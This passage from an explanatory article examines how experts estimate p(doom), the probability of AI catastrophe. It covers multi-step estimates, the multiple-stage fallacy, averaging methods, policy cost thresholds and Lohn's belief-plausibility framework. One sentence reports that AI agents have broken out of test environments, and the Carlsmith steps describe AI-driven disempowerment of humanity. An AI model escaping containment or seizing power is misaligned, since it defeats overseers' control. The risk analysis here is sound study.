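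| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his total to more than 10% and admitted in a footnote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Small changes in the probability of each step have large effects on the overall probability. Six steps at 50% each give 0.5^6, or 1.6%, while six steps at 80% each give 26%. Two people can therefore differ by a factor of 17 without either holding an extreme view about any step.

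Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of successive steps can easily forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened, and this usually makes the answer too low. For example, keeping AI under control might be either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But the correct figure is about 13%, because the steps tend to occur together. There is a 50% chance that control is hard, in which case all six steps have a 26% chance of happening, and the easy case adds almost nothing. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, and the chance of the second rises from 50% to 68%.

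Some critics think the method pushes estimates down even when people remember this. Hardly anyone likes to give a step a probability as high as 98%, so each extra step lowers the total a little more, and dividing any event into enough steps can make it look impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A list of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's total, for example, leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to make a biological weapon.

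Dividing an outcome into steps can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on which outcome is divided. The worried group in the 2023 study summarized its view as being that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires six things, each with an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 26% and p(doom) is 74%. Using 80% for each step can therefore produce either a fairly low risk or a very high one. Splitting an event into steps still helps, but anyone who does it should also split survival into steps and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

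A student on the debate programme Doom Debates estimated his probability of AI catastrophe by assigning a chance to each reason it might not happen. *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* lists a 15% chance that AGI isn't coming soon, a 1% chance that AI can't exceed humans and a 1% chance that it wouldn't be dangerous if it did. That left an 83% chance that none of these three reasons held. His initial overall estimate was only 3%, so most of his optimism came from later reasons, such as the idea that intelligent beings become moral. By the end of the debate, his estimate had risen to 8%.

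The probability of each step is uncertain, and people disagree about how to average over that uncertainty. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from AI that escapes control, and argued that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. In the invented example, the risk is equally likely to be 26% or almost nothing. The ordinary mean is 13%, which is the chance of disaster for someone who doesn't know which of the two risks is the real one. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is 0.4%. A commenter on the essay thought it vastly exaggerated how confident anyone should be in choosing the geometric mean.

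### The case against using these numbers for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities. But they argue that nobody has good grounds for any particular probability of extinction by AI, and that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them such grounds. If ministers want to stop companies from giving away AI models, they need more than a forecaster's hunch to justify the loss to everyone who would have benefited.

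An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable set of past cases for AI. Forecasters have tried extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these reveals much about whether people will lose control of superintelligence. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a tiny probability of catastrophe, but it would describe today's systems rather than the ones that people fear.

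A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit a modern civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones will occur and how much dust they would raise. Nobody has a comparable theory of how companies, governments and AI systems will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and judged them to be mostly speculation, much like anyone else's.

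A forecaster's record is a poor guide to how well she predicts very rare events, because exaggerating their probability worsens her score so little. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and she says 1%. If it doesn't happen, her logarithmic score (lower is better) is 0.01 instead of practically zero. If it does, she scores 4.6, while a colleague who gave the correct probability scores 13.8. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same except that he never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts by logarithmic score and about a trillion by Brier score.

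Those enormous numbers depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only one event in a hundred has a chance below 1%. If both answered the same 300 questions about unrelated one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of the events would happen. If the chance of each event were really 1%, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened, so the exaggeration in a 1% forecast would show. But the lack of comparison cases is again a problem, because nobody has 300 such questions that resemble extinction by AI.

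They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Readers also disagree about what a given figure means, so an official may find an estimate more or less alarming than the expert who gave it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

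Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 view that there was little evidence to change anyone's mind is now partly out of date. Since then, AI agents have broken out of test environments, and METR has estimated how much AI speeds up AI development. Both are evidence about the early steps in arguments such as Carlsmith's. The last steps, in which an AI's misbehavior leads to a catastrophe humanity can't recover from, remain as untested as they were in 2024.

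### The number behind a refusal

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding how probability works as a degree of belief. But their argument accepts that principle and disputes the evidence behind the estimates. A comment below their AI Snake Oil essay, posted under the name Aryeh Englander, is more damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, and Englander asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk.

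A government that refuses to use a number still has to decide, and its decision implies one. Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe, and suppose the government values avoiding that catastrophe at £10 trillion. The rule is worth having if the probability is above

£1 billion / (0.5 × £10 trillion) = 0.02%

A minister who rejects the rule because the risk is too uncertain is in effect treating the risk as below 0.02%. Even the superforecasters' median is 19 times that. If the rule cost £200 billion, the threshold would be 4%, just above the tournament experts' median and well below the worried group's 20%. A doctoral researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus likewise argues that p(doom) matters only as it relates to particular decisions. Many cheap precautions are worth taking on any estimate except one close to zero, so the disagreement over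 p(doom) matters mainly for expensive ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That works for the cheap rule, but it implicitly rejects the £200 billion rule, a position that may be right but isn't neutral. However, the calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and someone who values all future generations highly enough can use a tiny probability to justify almost any sacrifice. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible loss is infinite.

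Another commenter objected to this arithmetic because a single p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only because of the engineers. A low p(doom) can likewise reflect confidence that governments will act, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for inaction. Policymakers need two estimates, one with the rule and one without. The halving in the example is as much a guess as any p(doom), and AI has no obvious baseline without precautions, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

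A product manager at Metaculus defends forecasts as a way to hold people accountable, according to a summary of *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. If people state probabilities, others can see who predicts AI's progress accurately. This is a good reason to publish forecasts of progress, but in the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no link to opinions about extinction.

### Telling ignorance from chance

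A single percentage also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. She might put the probability of a star at 1/3, the share among the faces she has seen. But she has evidence for only one star in six faces, so her *belief*, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the *plausibility* is 4/6, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures how much she doesn't know.

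Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and what they don't know. A p(doom) of 25% could come from someone who assigns 25% for, 75% against and 0% to ignorance, or from someone who assigns 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% to ignorance, because in both cases a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe. The first person thinks she understands the danger, while the second thinks almost anything could happen. A policymaker might reasonably fund safeguards in response to the first estimate and research in response to the second.

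The sceptics and the worried group of 2023 initially gave probabilities of catastrophe that differed by a factor of 250. They could still have had the same evidence for catastrophe if the sceptics saw much more evidence against it, but this is only a possibility because nobody asked them. Lohn suggests that officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

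He concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that forecasters have had less practice at giving them. Experts' answers are also hard to combine. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, because each adds some evidence for it and neither has any against. If the remainders represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, a standard rule gives about 4%. An official who had heard only "15%" and "20%" could not tell which case applied.
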